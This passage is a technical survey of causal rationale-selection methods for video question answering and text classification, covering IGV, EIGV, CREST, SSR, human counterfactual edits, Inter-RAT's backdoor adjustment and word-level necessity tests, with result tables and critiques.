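IGV therefore assumes that the complement contains no information about the answer, a stronger assumption than its causal model implies. In that model, the complement adds no information once the rationale and the question are known. But a track by itself does make "race" more likely, and the question alone rules out many answers. The best prediction from a question and an irrelevant clip is the distribution of answers given the question alone, which is rarely uniform.

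*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (2023) shows that a model's prediction from the complement of a rationale can be far from uniform. The study used five-option questions for which people had marked the video segment that supports the answer. One model's accuracy was 59.4% with frames from the whole video and 59.1% with frames from outside the marked segment, while a version trained without any video reached 50.3%. For a larger model, the figures were 69.1%, 68.2% and 56.7%. The complement of a human rationale can therefore be almost as useful to a model as the whole video. One likely reason is that the image features are too coarse to distinguish between frames of the same scene.

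Li and colleagues' tuning experiments also suggest caution. Accuracy fell sharply on both data sets they used when λ₁ exceeded 5, but it was much less sensitive to λ₂.

### What the losses contribute

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on two data sets whose questions are mostly about what a video shows. MSVD-QA has about 50,000 questions and MSRVTT-QA about 243,000. Li and colleagues tested each combination of losses on their own network and on Co-Mem, an earlier one.

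| Training | MSVD-QA, own network | MSVD-QA, Co-Mem | MSRVTT-QA, own network | MSRVTT-QA, Co-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.1 | 34.6 | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Selection alone | 36.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Selection and uniform answer | 37.4 | 36.1 | 37.8 | 36.8 |
| Selection and agreement | 38.2 | 36.3 | 37.4 | 36.2 |
| All three losses | 40.8 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 37.3 |

Selecting clips without the other two losses hardly helped on MSRVTT-QA and lowered accuracy on MSVD-QA. Adding either loss improved on selection alone in every comparison, and adding both always worked best.

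Li and colleagues conclude that the two losses reinforce each other. With their own network on MSVD-QA, the losses add 1.4 and 2.2 points separately and 4.8 together, which supports the claim. With Co-Mem on the same data, they add 2.8 and 3.0 separately but only 4.4 together. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains in two of the four columns.

IGV reached 51.34% on NExT-QA, whose 47,700 questions include many about causes and the order of events. The best earlier method reached 50.01%. The improvement was smallest, at 0.43 points, on questions about causes. Li and colleagues did not report results for their own network without IGV on this data set, so some of the improvement may come from the network.

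All these tests used the standard test sets, where a track presumably suggests "race" about as reliably as in training. RUBi became less accurate under such conditions, while IGV became more accurate, so IGV probably did something besides removing shortcuts. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gains on MSVD-QA to stronger shortcuts in a smaller data set. But replacing clips also creates many new and varied training videos, which tends to help most when data are scarce.

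Li and colleagues also warn that the inserted clips may introduce new shortcuts. For example, a model could learn to ignore clips that look as if they came from a different video. That would satisfy the agreement loss, but it would not help with a track that was in the original video.

### EIGV: changing the rationale too

The same group's next method, EIGV, drops the uniform-answer loss and adds the sensitivity signal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant and Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering*, blend the rationales of two videos, together with their questions and answers:

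c* = λc + (1 − λ)c′, q* = λq + (1 − λ)q′, a* = λa + (1 − λ)a′.

If one video shows a girl riding a horse and the other a man surfing, the target becomes part "ride" and part "surf". EIGV blends the two complements in a separate random proportion, which does not affect the target. A contrastive loss keeps the model's answer vector similar when other clips replace the complement, and makes it different when other clips replace the rationale or another question replaces the original one. The second part of the loss assumes only that the answer should change without the rationale, which is weaker than assuming it should become uniform.

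EIGV raised the accuracy of HGA, an existing graph-based network, from 36.6% to 40.8% on MSVD-QA and from 50.0% to 53.7% on NExT-QA. Mixup, a standard technique that blends whole videos without a selector, raised it to 38.3% and 51.8%. Mixup therefore achieved about two fifths of EIGV's gain on MSVD-QA and half of its gain on NExT-QA without separating causes from shortcuts.

### Whether IGV finds the right clips

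Neither paper measured whether its method selected the right clips. Both picture the selected clips for a few questions, including one where the selection is incomplete. In *Causality Model for Semantic Understanding on Videos*, a doctoral thesis that covers both methods, Li (2023) acknowledges that answer accuracy was only an indirect measure and that human annotations were missing.

*Can I Trust Your Answer?*, which three of IGV's developers co-wrote, provides such annotations for 8,911 NExT-QA questions. The marked segments average about 7 seconds, in videos of about 40 seconds. Intersection over prediction (IoP) is the share of the predicted segment that lies inside the marked one. Intersection over union (IoU) also penalises missing part of the marked segment. An answer counts as grounded if it is right and its IoP is at least 0.5. The table gives all results in per cent. VGT is a network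 of similar accuracy that uses no interventions, and its segments come from its attention weights.

| | Right answers | Right and grounded | Mean IoP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 82.1 | 72.1 | 61.2 |
| VGT | 50.9 | 12.7 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| IGV | 50.1 | 10.2 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| Random baseline | 20.0 | 1.7 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

The baseline's IoP and IoU are equal, which is possible only if its segments always contain the marked ones, so it seems to predict the whole video. If so, the proportion of relevant material in IGV's segments is hardly higher than in the whole video.

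IGV answered 50.1% of questions correctly, and its segments had an IoP of at least 0.5 for 18.9% of questions. If right answers and good segments were unrelated, 9.5% of questions would have both and count as grounded. The actual figure is 10.2%, so choosing a good segment had little connection with answering correctly.

The conversion to segments may be unfair to IGV. The study used the shortest span that contained all the selected clips, so a selector that picked the first and last clips would be treated as having selected the whole video. The study also did not test IGV's network without the interventions, so the selector might have been even worse without them. Still, the results do not support the impression the pictures give.

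### Grounding in 2025 and 2026

Later methods ground more answers, but most are still far from human performance. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 21.5% grounded accuracy for its method, GroundFormer, and at most 18.8% for CRA-GQA, a 2025 method based on causal intervention. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reaches 32.1% with a seven-billion-parameter video-language model. In *TimeThink* (2026), rewarding such a model for finding the right segments while it reasons added only 0.9 points.

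Seo and colleagues found that some methods choose nearly the same segment regardless of the question. CRA-GQA's segments for different questions about the same video overlapped with an average IoU of 88.9%, compared with 21.3% for the marked segments. GroundFormer lets the question influence the video features before it selects a segment, which reduced the average to 28.2%. If the selector barely responds to the question, we can't expect swapping clips to reveal a cause.

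Du, Krim and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fine-Grained Evidence Disentanglement in VideoQA*, apply IGV's approach to small image patches instead of whole clips. They argue that EIGV's blending does not fully remove the shortcut. Their method, CREDiT, replaces the features of the complement with random noise or with features from another example, and requires the right answer in both cases. Unlike IGV, it also penalises large rationales. A further input keeps the complement and replaces the rationale with noise, to show which answer the complement suggests. This makes CREDiT closer to methods that train a shortcut branch than to those that require a uniform answer from the complement.

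Other recent methods edit the video without using a selector. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the question and its answer to judge whether mirroring or reversing a video should change the right answer, then makes the edit. For example, mirroring changes the direction a car is moving but not its colour. *Behavior Pack Optimization for Video MLLM Post-Training* (2026) trains on original and edited versions together, because models often give the same answer after the evidence for it has been removed.

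A model may also change its answer merely because someone has edited the video. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, control for this on a related task, finding when a described event happens. They black out the frames that show the event, or the same number of frames elsewhere as a placebo. If d_E and d_O are the resulting drops in the log-probability of the right answer, the model's dependence on the evidence is

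ψ = d_E − d_O.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.4 points but barely changed ψ. Rewarding only a large d_E taught the model to react to any edit. When Jin and colleagues rewarded the difference and also limited d_O, ψ rose by 1.63 from a starting value of about 0.2, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points. Adding this objective to reinforcement learning for accuracy raised ψ and kept the accuracy gain.

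IGV's agreement loss is a partial version of the placebo, since it requires the answer to stay the same when clips outside the rationale are edited. But Jin and colleagues train with human annotations of when each event happens, so they know which frames are the evidence, while IGV relies on its selector's guess.

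## Editing texts: rewriting the rationale or replacing the shortcut words

DIR and IGV keep the rationale and the label, and swap everything else. Several methods for text instead keep the complement, rewrite the rationale to support the opposite label, and flip the label. The model then trains on both the original and edited texts, a technique called counterfactual data augmentation.

Rewriting the rationale provides the sensitivity signal and also weakens shortcuts. For example, Plyler and colleagues change "smells great" to "smells awful" in a beer review but keep "tastes terrific". Let X₁ be the smell text, X₂ the taste text and Y the smell label. If every edit in the data set is like this one, p(Y | X₂) equals p(Y), so the mutual information I(X₂; Y) falls to zero. I(X₁; Y) doesn't change, because the smell text still matches the label as often as before.

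### How many wrong edits the method tolerates

When the selector picks the taste text by mistake, the smell text loses information instead. Let α be the share of reviews in which this happens. Plyler and colleagues assume that the mistakes are random and that the new text always fits the new label. The augmented data then have

p(Y | X₁) → α · p(Y) + (1 − α) · p(Y | X₁)

p(Y | X₂) → (1 − α) · p(Y) + α · p(Y | X₂).

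For example, suppose the smell text and the taste text each match the smell label in 75% of reviews, and positive and negative labels are equally common. If the error rate α is 0.2, the smell text matches the label in 70% of the augmented data and the taste text in 55%. If α is 0.6, the smell text matches in 60% and the taste text in 65%, so the shortcut is the better predictor. When both texts start out equally informative, the two formulas give the same value at α = 0.5, so α must be below 0.5 for the smell text to be the better predictor.

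Plyler and colleagues count the augmentation as a success if the taste text loses more information about the label than the smell text does. A stricter test is whether the smell text then predicts the label better than the taste text. The table gives the highest error rate that each test allows when the smell text matches the label in 75% of the original reviews.

| Taste text matches the smell label in | Taste text loses more information | Smell text is the better predictor afterwards |
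|---|---|---|
| 60% | α below 8% | α below 71% |
| 75% | α below 50% | α below 50% |
| 85% | α below 76% | α below 42% |

In the first row, the taste text carries only 0.03 bits about the label, so editing can remove no more than that. The smell text carries 0.19 bits, and an error rate of 8% is enough to remove 0.03 of them. With a weak shortcut, the first test therefore allows only a low error rate, although the smell text remains more informative than the taste text at much higher rates. With a strong shortcut, an error rate of 60% would count as a success, but the next selector would still have an incentive to choose the taste text. At α = 1, the result is the same as for the reversed split in two-piece graphs.

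### Training the rewriter

Plyler and colleagues first train an ordinary selector and predictor, and freeze both. They then train two masked language models, networks that fill in blanked-out words. One writes text for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. Each receives a review with the opposite label and with the rationale blanked out, and minimises

λ₁ · L_label − λ₂ · L_real.

L_label is low when the frozen model predicts the new label from the rewritten review. L_real is the loss of another network, which is trained to distinguish rewritten reviews from real ones with that label, so the rewriter's objective improves when this network fails. Gradients pass through the frozen model to the rewriter without changing the frozen model's weights. The rewriter finishes its work before the second selector starts training, so no stop-gradient is needed between them.

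A drawback is that the frozen model is used to check edits meant to correct its own mistakes. If the model relies on taste, an edit that rewrites a taste phrase passes the check.

Even when the selector finds the right sentence, the edit can be incomplete. In one example from Plyler et al., the rewriter changes a beer's mild grain smell to caramel malt and toffee. But it leaves the next words, "generic beer aroma, without much to pick out specifically", in a review now labeled positive for smell.

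### Results on beer and hotel reviews

The tests used hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and two versions of the RateBeer reviews. One version kept the natural correlations between aspects, and the other had weaker correlations. Rationales contained 10% of the words. As a control, the researchers also rewrote rationales without flipping the label, which adds new text but should not weaken the shortcut. The table shows precision, the percentage of words in the rationales that people had also marked.

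| Target | Original data | Rewritten, same label | Rewritten, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, correlated | 56.3 | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Smell, correlated | 45.4 | 41.7 | 61.8 |
| Palate, correlated | 35.0 | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| Appearance, less correlated | 86.9 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Smell, less correlated | 79.7 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Palate, less correlated | 46.4 | 66.0 | 67.8 |
| Hotel location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 39.8 |

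On the correlated reviews, rewriting alone lowered precision and flipping the label raised it, which is good evidence that weakening the shortcut caused the gain. On the less correlated reviews, most of the improvement came from rewriting alone, and the method made results worse for appearance. This fits the analysis, since a weak shortcut allows few errors. However, the averages are noisy because they come from only six runs per beer data set and nine for hotels. The standard deviation for ordinary training was as high as 29 points, partly because some runs failed completely.

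In all seven tests, replacing words in the rationale with dictionary antonyms gave lower precision than no augmentation, so the quality of the rewriting matters a great deal.

Accuracy on the correlated development reviews rose or fell by only two or three points. Plyler's team did not measure accuracy on data where the shortcut fails, so the evidence is about rationales, not robustness.

The gains are also larger than the theory allows. The augmentation helped even though the first selector's precision for smell was only 45%. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) acknowledge that the theory predicts no benefit at the earlier selectors' error rates, but they argue that the original analysis assumed the worst kind of mistake.

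### Repeating the edit with a better selector

If augmentation improves the selector, it can make better edits. Plyler and Chi therefore repeat the procedure, starting from the original reviews each time. Training a new rewriter for every round would take a lot of compute, so they select one sentence as the rationale and replace it with a sentence that the selector picked from a review with the opposite label.

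This method can make a milder mistake. Suppose the selector wrongly removes "It tastes fantastic" but inserts a sentence about smell. The new review reads "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." It makes no sense, but the taste text is gone, so the edit doesn't strengthen the shortcut. If β is the probability that the inserted sentence is about smell, the formulas above still hold with α replaced by

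(1 + α − β) / 2.

With α = 0.4 and β = 0.9, the effective error rate is 25%. But if the inserted sentences are wrong as often as the removed ones, then β = 1 − α and the effective error rate is still α. The benefit therefore depends on choosing the inserted sentences more carefully than the removed ones. Plyler and Chi take inserted sentences only from reviews that the model classified correctly, and only from the 10% in each class where it was most confident. This works if confident predictions tend to come from smell sentences, but a strong shortcut could prevent that.

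In a simplified model with one smell feature and one taste feature, repetition provably lowers the error rate if that rate starts below a threshold. If it starts above the threshold, each round makes the selector worse, until the smell text carries no information about the label. The threshold is one half when the two features are equally informative.

The next table gives the precision of one-sentence rationales, averaged over three runs. The first round is the same as the non-iterative method, except that it swaps sentences instead of generating text.

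| Target | No augmentation | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| Beer smell | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 |
| Beer palate | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 |
| Hotel location | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| Hotel service | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 |

The procedure stopped within five rounds. For smell, it turned a mediocre selector into a very good one, with a standard deviation of only 2.8 points. For palate and cleanliness, the standard deviations were 21 and 17 points, so some runs probably settled on the wrong aspect. Plyler and Chi saw this with restaurant reviews written by a language model, where two of three runs converged on sentences about food and the third on something else. Since the training data contain no human marks, a user would need some other way to detect that a run had settled on the wrong aspect.

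### CREST: editing and then comparing rationales

*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) trains the editor more simply. A selector blanks out words, up to a chosen share of the text, and the language model T5 learns to restore them, given the correct label at the start of the text. To create a counterfactual example, *CREST* puts the opposite label there instead.

They then train a new selector and predictor on pairs of original and edited texts, minimising

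L_original + μ · L_edited + λ · (‖z − z\*‖² + ‖z′ − z′\*‖²).

The first two terms are classification losses. In the third, z and z′ are the new selector's choices in the original and edited text, z\* marks the words the first selector blanked out, and z′\* marks the words the editor inserted. This term therefore trains the new selector to find the decisive words in the same places in both versions. But the first selector defines those places, so the new selector also learns the first one's mistakes.

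Treviso and colleagues measured two properties of the edits. Validity is the share of edited texts to which a separate classifier assigns the intended label. Closeness is the edit distance from the original relative to length, so a lower number means a smaller change. On IMDB film reviews, the results were:

| Editor | Validity | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4% | 0.14 |
| CREST, 30% of words blanked out | 75.8% | 0.33 |
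| CREST, 50% of words blanked out | 93.2% | 0.66 |

CREST's edits are as valid as human edits only when they change several times as much of the review. Such large edits probably change many shortcuts too, and a shortcut that changes along with the label still predicts it. About a quarter of CREST's smaller edits fail to produce the intended sentiment. Discarding edits that the model's own predictor misclassified raised validity from 75.8% to 86.4%. In a small study with two raters per data set, the raters also judged human edits more valid and natural than CREST's.

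Treviso's team used the 30% version for training. Paired training on film reviews raised accuracy on four other sentiment data sets by about one percentage point each. On SST-2, which consists of short excerpts from film reviews, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 81.1%. The standard deviations were about as large as the gains, or larger. On SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs much like MNLI, paired training lowered accuracy on human-edited examples from 71.1% to 67.0%.

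The rationales improved somewhat more. On film reviews, their agreement with human marks rose from 0.673 to 0.690 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Rewriting the rationale changed the model's prediction in 86.4% of cases, up from 81.2%. The editor used in this test was similar to the one that produced the training texts, which may have given models trained on those texts an advantage.

### Finding shortcut words with a few human marks

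The methods described so far do not identify shortcuts. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents SSR, a method that finds shortcut words by comparing a selector's choices with human ones. SSR requires human-marked rationales for 25% of the training texts.

The researchers first train an ordinary rationale-based model without the human marks and assume that its rationales will mix real evidence with shortcuts. They then run it on the marked texts. Three or more consecutive words that the model selected but people did not mark count as a shortcut. In one negative film review, this procedure finds a phrase about the film's lukewarm response on review sites. Such a response is associated with bad films but isn't a reason to dislike one.

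SSR uses these phrases in two ways. First, it applies a uniform-answer loss like IGV's when the predictor receives only the shortcut. A variant trains a network to imitate the vectors of known shortcuts, freezes it, and applies it to the unmarked texts. Second, SSR augments the data by replacing the shortcut words while keeping the human-marked rationale and the label. The replacements are either random words or words with similar vectors from the most similar text, excluding words that people marked as evidence.

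The table shows the uniform-loss version's overlap F1 with human marks. The baseline has the same 25% of marks but does not use the shortcuts.

| Data set | Baseline | SSR | SSR, random words | SSR, similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 35.6 |
| Questions about passages (MultiRC) | 55.4 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 42.7 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 43.0 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 50.2 |
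| Medical trials | 25.1 | 26.8 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 40.7 | 46.6 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

Replacing shortcut words usually helped, and on four data sets similar words worked better as replacements than random ones. On MultiRC, replacement with similar words lowered the overlap by 13.5 points, while classification improved slightly. Yue and colleagues found that results on this data set improved as people marked more texts, up to about 15%, and then got worse. This may be because people mark only some of the adequate evidence, so the procedure also treats real evidence as a shortcut.

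The benefit was clearest on new data. When models trained on film reviews classified the excerpts in SST-2, the baseline had an F1 of 75.9, SSR 79.4, and SSR with similar words 82.4. Adding similar-word augmentation to the baseline raised its F1 only to 76.4. On IMDB, which resembles the training data, all four scored between 89 and 91.

SSR avoids the circularity of methods that rely on their own selector, because the marks show where the selector went wrong. But SSR can only learn about shortcuts that the first model selected in the marked texts.

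### Human editors

People can also make the edits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers 65 cents per text to revise film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. The workers had to make each text fit the opposite label (or a different one, for SNLI), keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%.

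They trained BERT, a standard language model, on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half original and half revised. Here is its accuracy in per cent:

| Test data | All original | Half revised |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Revised film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Training on the revised reviews lowered scores by 1.7 points on familiar data but raised them by about four points on each of the other sources. The revised reviews also helped four simpler models on those sources in 11 of 12 comparisons. In a linear model, words such as "romantic" and "horror" stopped predicting sentiment because editors had left them in place when reversing a review's sentiment.

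Different editors change different parts of a text. When two people revised the same review, only 25.5% of the positions changed by either person were changed by both. A review usually contains several reasons for its label, and an edit may change only some of them.

Joshi and He (2021) show in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* how editing texts can do harm. Take the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something", which is true of the scene described. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The words "two children" then occur with both labels, so a model trained on this pair learns to rely on the verb and ignore the number. It will miss the error if a later statement mentions three children. Training on such pairs cannot distinguish an unedited cause from a shortcut, because each appears with both labels.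 Joshi and He prove that, in a linear model, training on edits works worse than training on ordinary data if the edited causes carry too little of the signal.

They then sorted human edits of SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type. The model trained on edits that only inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On edits that added or removed a negation, the insertion-trained model scored 55.0% and the model trained on ordinary data scored 69.3%. Using more types of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, improved accuracy on MNLI.

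Edited SNLI examples improved results on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Above that number, ordinary examples worked better. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, also found no advantage over similar amounts of ordinary data, and sometimes less robustness on difficult examples. Editing may have helped more with film reviews because they are long and editors often changed several passages, whereas changing one word is enough for a short statement.

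Automatic methods probably have the same weakness. Plyler and Chi replace one sentence per review, so any other sentence about smell stays in the text and occurs with both labels.

### Whether an edit changes only its target

Editors can also introduce new patterns. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Editing style alone doesn't reveal the sentiment, since people revised both positive and negative reviews, but a model could learn one rule for originals and another for revisions. On SNLI, the same check was at most three points more accurate than always guessing the larger group.

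On SNLI, editors often created a contradiction by inserting "not" or "no", which strengthened the existing shortcut of predicting contradiction from negation words. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

Generated edits have their own patterns. Plyler, Green and Chi found that their rewriter's phrases were less varied than the phrases it replaced. A selector might learn to recognise these stock phrases, which would not help it find the text about smell in a real review.

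Instruction-following language models offer more control over edits, because a researcher can specify both what to change and what to keep, as Ravuru and Srivastava did in UNMASK. But even a well-controlled edit helps training only if the model being trained relies on the edited feature, and in their sentiment task it did not.

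## Text rationales by backdoor adjustment and by tests of necessity

Rewriting a text can introduce the rewriter's own patterns. Two methods from 2023 avoid this by applying causal formulas inside the model instead of writing new text. Inter-RAT tries to correct for a hidden common cause of the text and the rationale. Causal rationalization removes selected words one at a time to measure how much the prediction depends on each.

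### The backdoor formula

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a criminal case. A man punches another in a quarrel, and the victim falls, hits his head and dies, although the attacker tries to revive him. The right charge is manslaughter. But intentional homicide is more common in the court data and usually appears with words about violence and death, so a model tends to select those words and ignore the ones that indicate negligence.

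They attribute such errors to a confounder, or common cause. In their causal graph, the confounder D influences the text X, the rationale R and the label Y. The text also influences the rationale, which influences the label. The graph therefore contains two "backdoor paths" that carry correlation without causation: X ← D → R and R ← D → Y.

If D is known, backdoor adjustment removes the first of these correlations:

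P(R | do(X)) = Σ_d P(R | X, d) · P(d).

Ordinary conditioning gives the same sum with P(d | X) in place of P(d). The adjustment therefore weights each value of D by how common it is overall rather than among similar texts.

The beer example with a hidden brand shows the difference. Half the brands are good, and the smell label is positive for 82% of beers from good brands and 18% of beers from bad ones, whatever the taste text says. Among reviews with favourable taste text, 90% concern good brands. Conditioning on favourable taste text gives

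0.9 · 0.82 + 0.1 · 0.18 = 75.6% positive smell labels,

while the adjustment gives

0.5 · 0.82 + 0.5 · 0.18 = 50%.

The second figure is the one that intervening on the taste text would give.

Now suppose nobody recorded the brand, so the researcher uses a stand-in, such as price, that matches the brand's quality 80% of the time. Among reviews with favourable taste text, the smell label is positive in 80.3% of cases when the price is high and 62.3% when it is low. Averaging these with equal weights gives 71.3%.

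| Variable used for the adjustment | Estimated share of positive smell labels |
|---|---|
| None | 75.6% |
| Stand-in that matches the brand's quality 80% of the time | 71.3% |
| Stand-in that matches it 95% of the time | 60.1% |
| The brand's quality itself | 50% |

The backdoor adjustment formula is exact, but the accuracy of its result depends on how accurately D is measured. Adjusting for a stand-in that matches D 80% of the time removes only about a sixth of the false effect.

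### What Inter-RAT uses as the confounder

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the confounder is usually hard to observe, so they use the set of labels as a stand-in because labels are partly observable effects of the confounder. They assign each class i a vector v_i and set P(i) to that class's share of the data.

Literally adjusting for the label would be a mistake. Once the label is known, the text adds no information about it, so the sum would give 50% for both favourable smell text and favourable taste text. The correct figure for smell text, which determines the label, is 90%.

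Inter-RAT avoids this result because it never estimates separate probabilities within each class. For each word j, it compares the word's vector x_j with every class vector and turns the similarities into weights λ_i that sum to one. The probability of selecting the word is then

softmax(W₁ · x_j + W₂ · Σ_i λ_i · P(i) · v_i),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices.

The sum over classes should be outside the softmax, but that takes a lot of computation, so Yue and colleagues move it inside. This approximation, the normalised weighted geometric mean, can differ from the exact result. If a word's probability of selection is 0.95 under one value of D and 0.27 under another, and the two values are equally common, the exact average is 0.61 and the approximation gives 0.73.

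The second backdoor path runs between the rationale and the label. In principle this path should not exist, because the rationale is supposed to contain everything the prediction depends on, but Yue and colleagues argue that the length target creates it. If the target is half the words of "He thinks this beer smells great and tastes terrific", the selector has to include "and tastes terrific" along with "smells great". They therefore apply the same formula in the predictor, with the vector for the whole rationale in place of x_j.

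### Results for Inter-RAT

The main test used beer reviews with their natural correlations between aspects. The next table gives the overlap F1 with human marks. The last column comes from *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which later retrained the basic select-then-predict design and compared it with Inter-RAT's published figures.

| Aspect, share of words selected | Basic design | Invariant Rationalization | Inter-RAT | Basic design, trained again in 2024 |
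|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 23.6 | 36.2 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| Appearance, 20% | 42.0 | 62.8 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| Smell, 10% | 37.6 | 40.1 | 51.1 | 43.5 |
| Smell, 20% | 43.5 | 37.5 | 52.8 | 67.7 |
| Palate, 10% | 24.0 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 52.4 |
| Palate, 20% | 27.8 | 33.5 | 36.4 | 47.0 |

In the original comparison, Inter-RAT had the highest F1 for every aspect and length, including 30%. It led the basic design by up to 31 points, but led DARE, an earlier method from the same group, by only 1 to 5. In the later comparison, the basic design, which has no causal correction, beat Inter-RAT's published scores in eight of nine settings. The exception was smell at 10%, where the standard deviation was 21.7 points, so some runs probably failed.

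The two teams may have prepared the data or tuned the networks differently, but the basic design's score for appearance at 10% differs by 36 points between the two papers, more than any gain that Yue and colleagues report. On hotel reviews, where the 2024 study also ran Inter-RAT itself, the basic design outscored it in six of nine settings, once by only 0.1 points.

On film reviews, Inter-RAT reached an F1 of 35.7, compared with 24.1 for the basic design and 34.9 for the best competing method. With BERT as the encoder, Inter-RAT raised F1 from 32.6 to 36.5. Recall rose from 26.1% to 43.1%, while precision fell from 43.4% to 31.7%, so the rationales covered more of the evidence but contained more irrelevant words.

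The court data contained 134,739 cases without human rationales. Inter-RAT predicted the charge with an F1 of 85.9, compared with 79.0 for the basic design. Three raters with training in law and computer science scored the rationales for 100 cases on a scale of 1 to 5. Inter-RAT averaged 4.29, DARE 4.22 and the basic design 3.49.

One ablation kept the adjustment in the selector but removed it from the predictor. Yue and colleagues compared how well this version and the full method classified about 30,000 palate reviews. The two performed similarly when rationales were short, but the full method did better as the length target rose. This fits their account of the second backdoor path. However, the reviews came from the ordinary development set, where comments on other aspects help predict the palate score, so better classification does not show that the predictor had stopped using those comments.

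### Whether anything was adjusted for

Inter-RAT's "do" operation does not change any text. Backdoor adjustment does not require such changes, because it calculates the effect of an intervention from observational data. The calculation is valid if the researcher has measured D and D accounts for every backdoor path.

Applying the formula to a selector is odd, though, because an ordinary trained selector responds only to the text and some random sampling noise, so P(R | do(X)) and P(R | X) are the same. Confounding enters earlier, through the training data, where it affects which words predict the label and therefore which ones the selector learns to choose. The class vectors record no property of a beer or a court case that could undo this. In their paper on d-separation, Liu and colleagues make a similar objection about unobserved confounders. They also show a review in which Inter-RAT,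 predicting smell, selects the smell text but also "felt very smooth", which describes the palate.

Yue and colleagues note that Inter-RAT's computation is close to a label embedding, a common technique that gives a classifier a vector for each class to compare with the text. NeurJudge, a specialised model for court cases, uses the same kind of formula without P(i) and predicted the charge slightly better than Inter-RAT, with an F1 of 87.0. They suggest that NeurJudge benefits from learning the charge, the law article and the sentence together.

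Only the weights P(i) distinguish the adjustment from a label embedding, and they have no effect when the classes are equally common. The film data contain 800 positive and 800 negative training reviews, so both weights are one half, a constant that the learned matrix W₂ can absorb. The improvement on film reviews must therefore come from something else, most likely the class vectors.

The weights can matter when one class is much more common. For beer appearance, Yue and colleagues set them to 20/21 and 1/21, and overlap fell when they set both to one half. They conclude that the true distribution is critical for the adjustment. Another explanation is that the unequal weights suit a data set made up mostly of positive reviews. To rule this out, they scored the two classes separately and found that equal weights also hurt the negative reviews, but the appearance test set contains only 14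 negative reviews.

Better evidence would come from data in which the confounder is recorded. Researchers could hide the brand from Inter-RAT, compute the exact sum over brands, and compare the two results. They could also change how strongly the brand affects the taste text, which should leave a properly adjusted prediction unchanged. An easier control would replace the class vectors with the same number of vectors unrelated to the classes. If the rationales were just as good, the benefit would come from the extra parameters.

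### Causal rationalization: removing one word at a time

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, do change an input, though only the predictor's. They imagine an annotator who first marks the important words in a text and then decides on a label from those words alone. Let m be the set of marked words, and let Y(m) be the label that would result from marking exactly that set. For a label y and a text X, they define three probabilities:

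- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that choosing m would produce y, in a case where both the selection and the label were different: P(Y(m) = y | selection ≠ m, label ≠ y, X).
- The probability of necessity is the chance that a different selection would have changed the label, in a case where the selection was m and the label was y: P(Y(not m) ≠ y | selection = m, label = y, X).
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that m produces y and a different selection does not: P(Y(m) = y and Y(not m) ≠ y | X).

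A rationale of r words has 2^r − 1 alternatives, which is far too many to test. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a version of the third probability for one word j, with all other choices held fixed:

PNS_j = P(Y(m) = y and Y(m without j) ≠ y | X).

Nobody can observe both labels for the same text, so the estimate depends on assumptions. Consistency means that the label observed under a selection is the one that deliberately choosing that selection would produce. Ignorability means that, given the text, the selection is independent of the possible labels, which requires the text to contain all the relevant information. Monotonicity means that removing a selected word never turns a wrong label into the right one. Under all three,

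PNS_j = P(Y = y | m, X) − P(Y = y | m without j, X).

Without monotonicity, this difference is only a lower bound, and the bound is zero if the difference is negative. For example, if the right label has a probability of 0.9 with the word and 0.6 without it, the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

Both probabilities come from the predictor. The method runs it once on the rationale and again on a counterfactual rationale with word j removed. Training then minimises

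cross-entropy + λ · length penalty − μ · average of log(PNS_j + 1).

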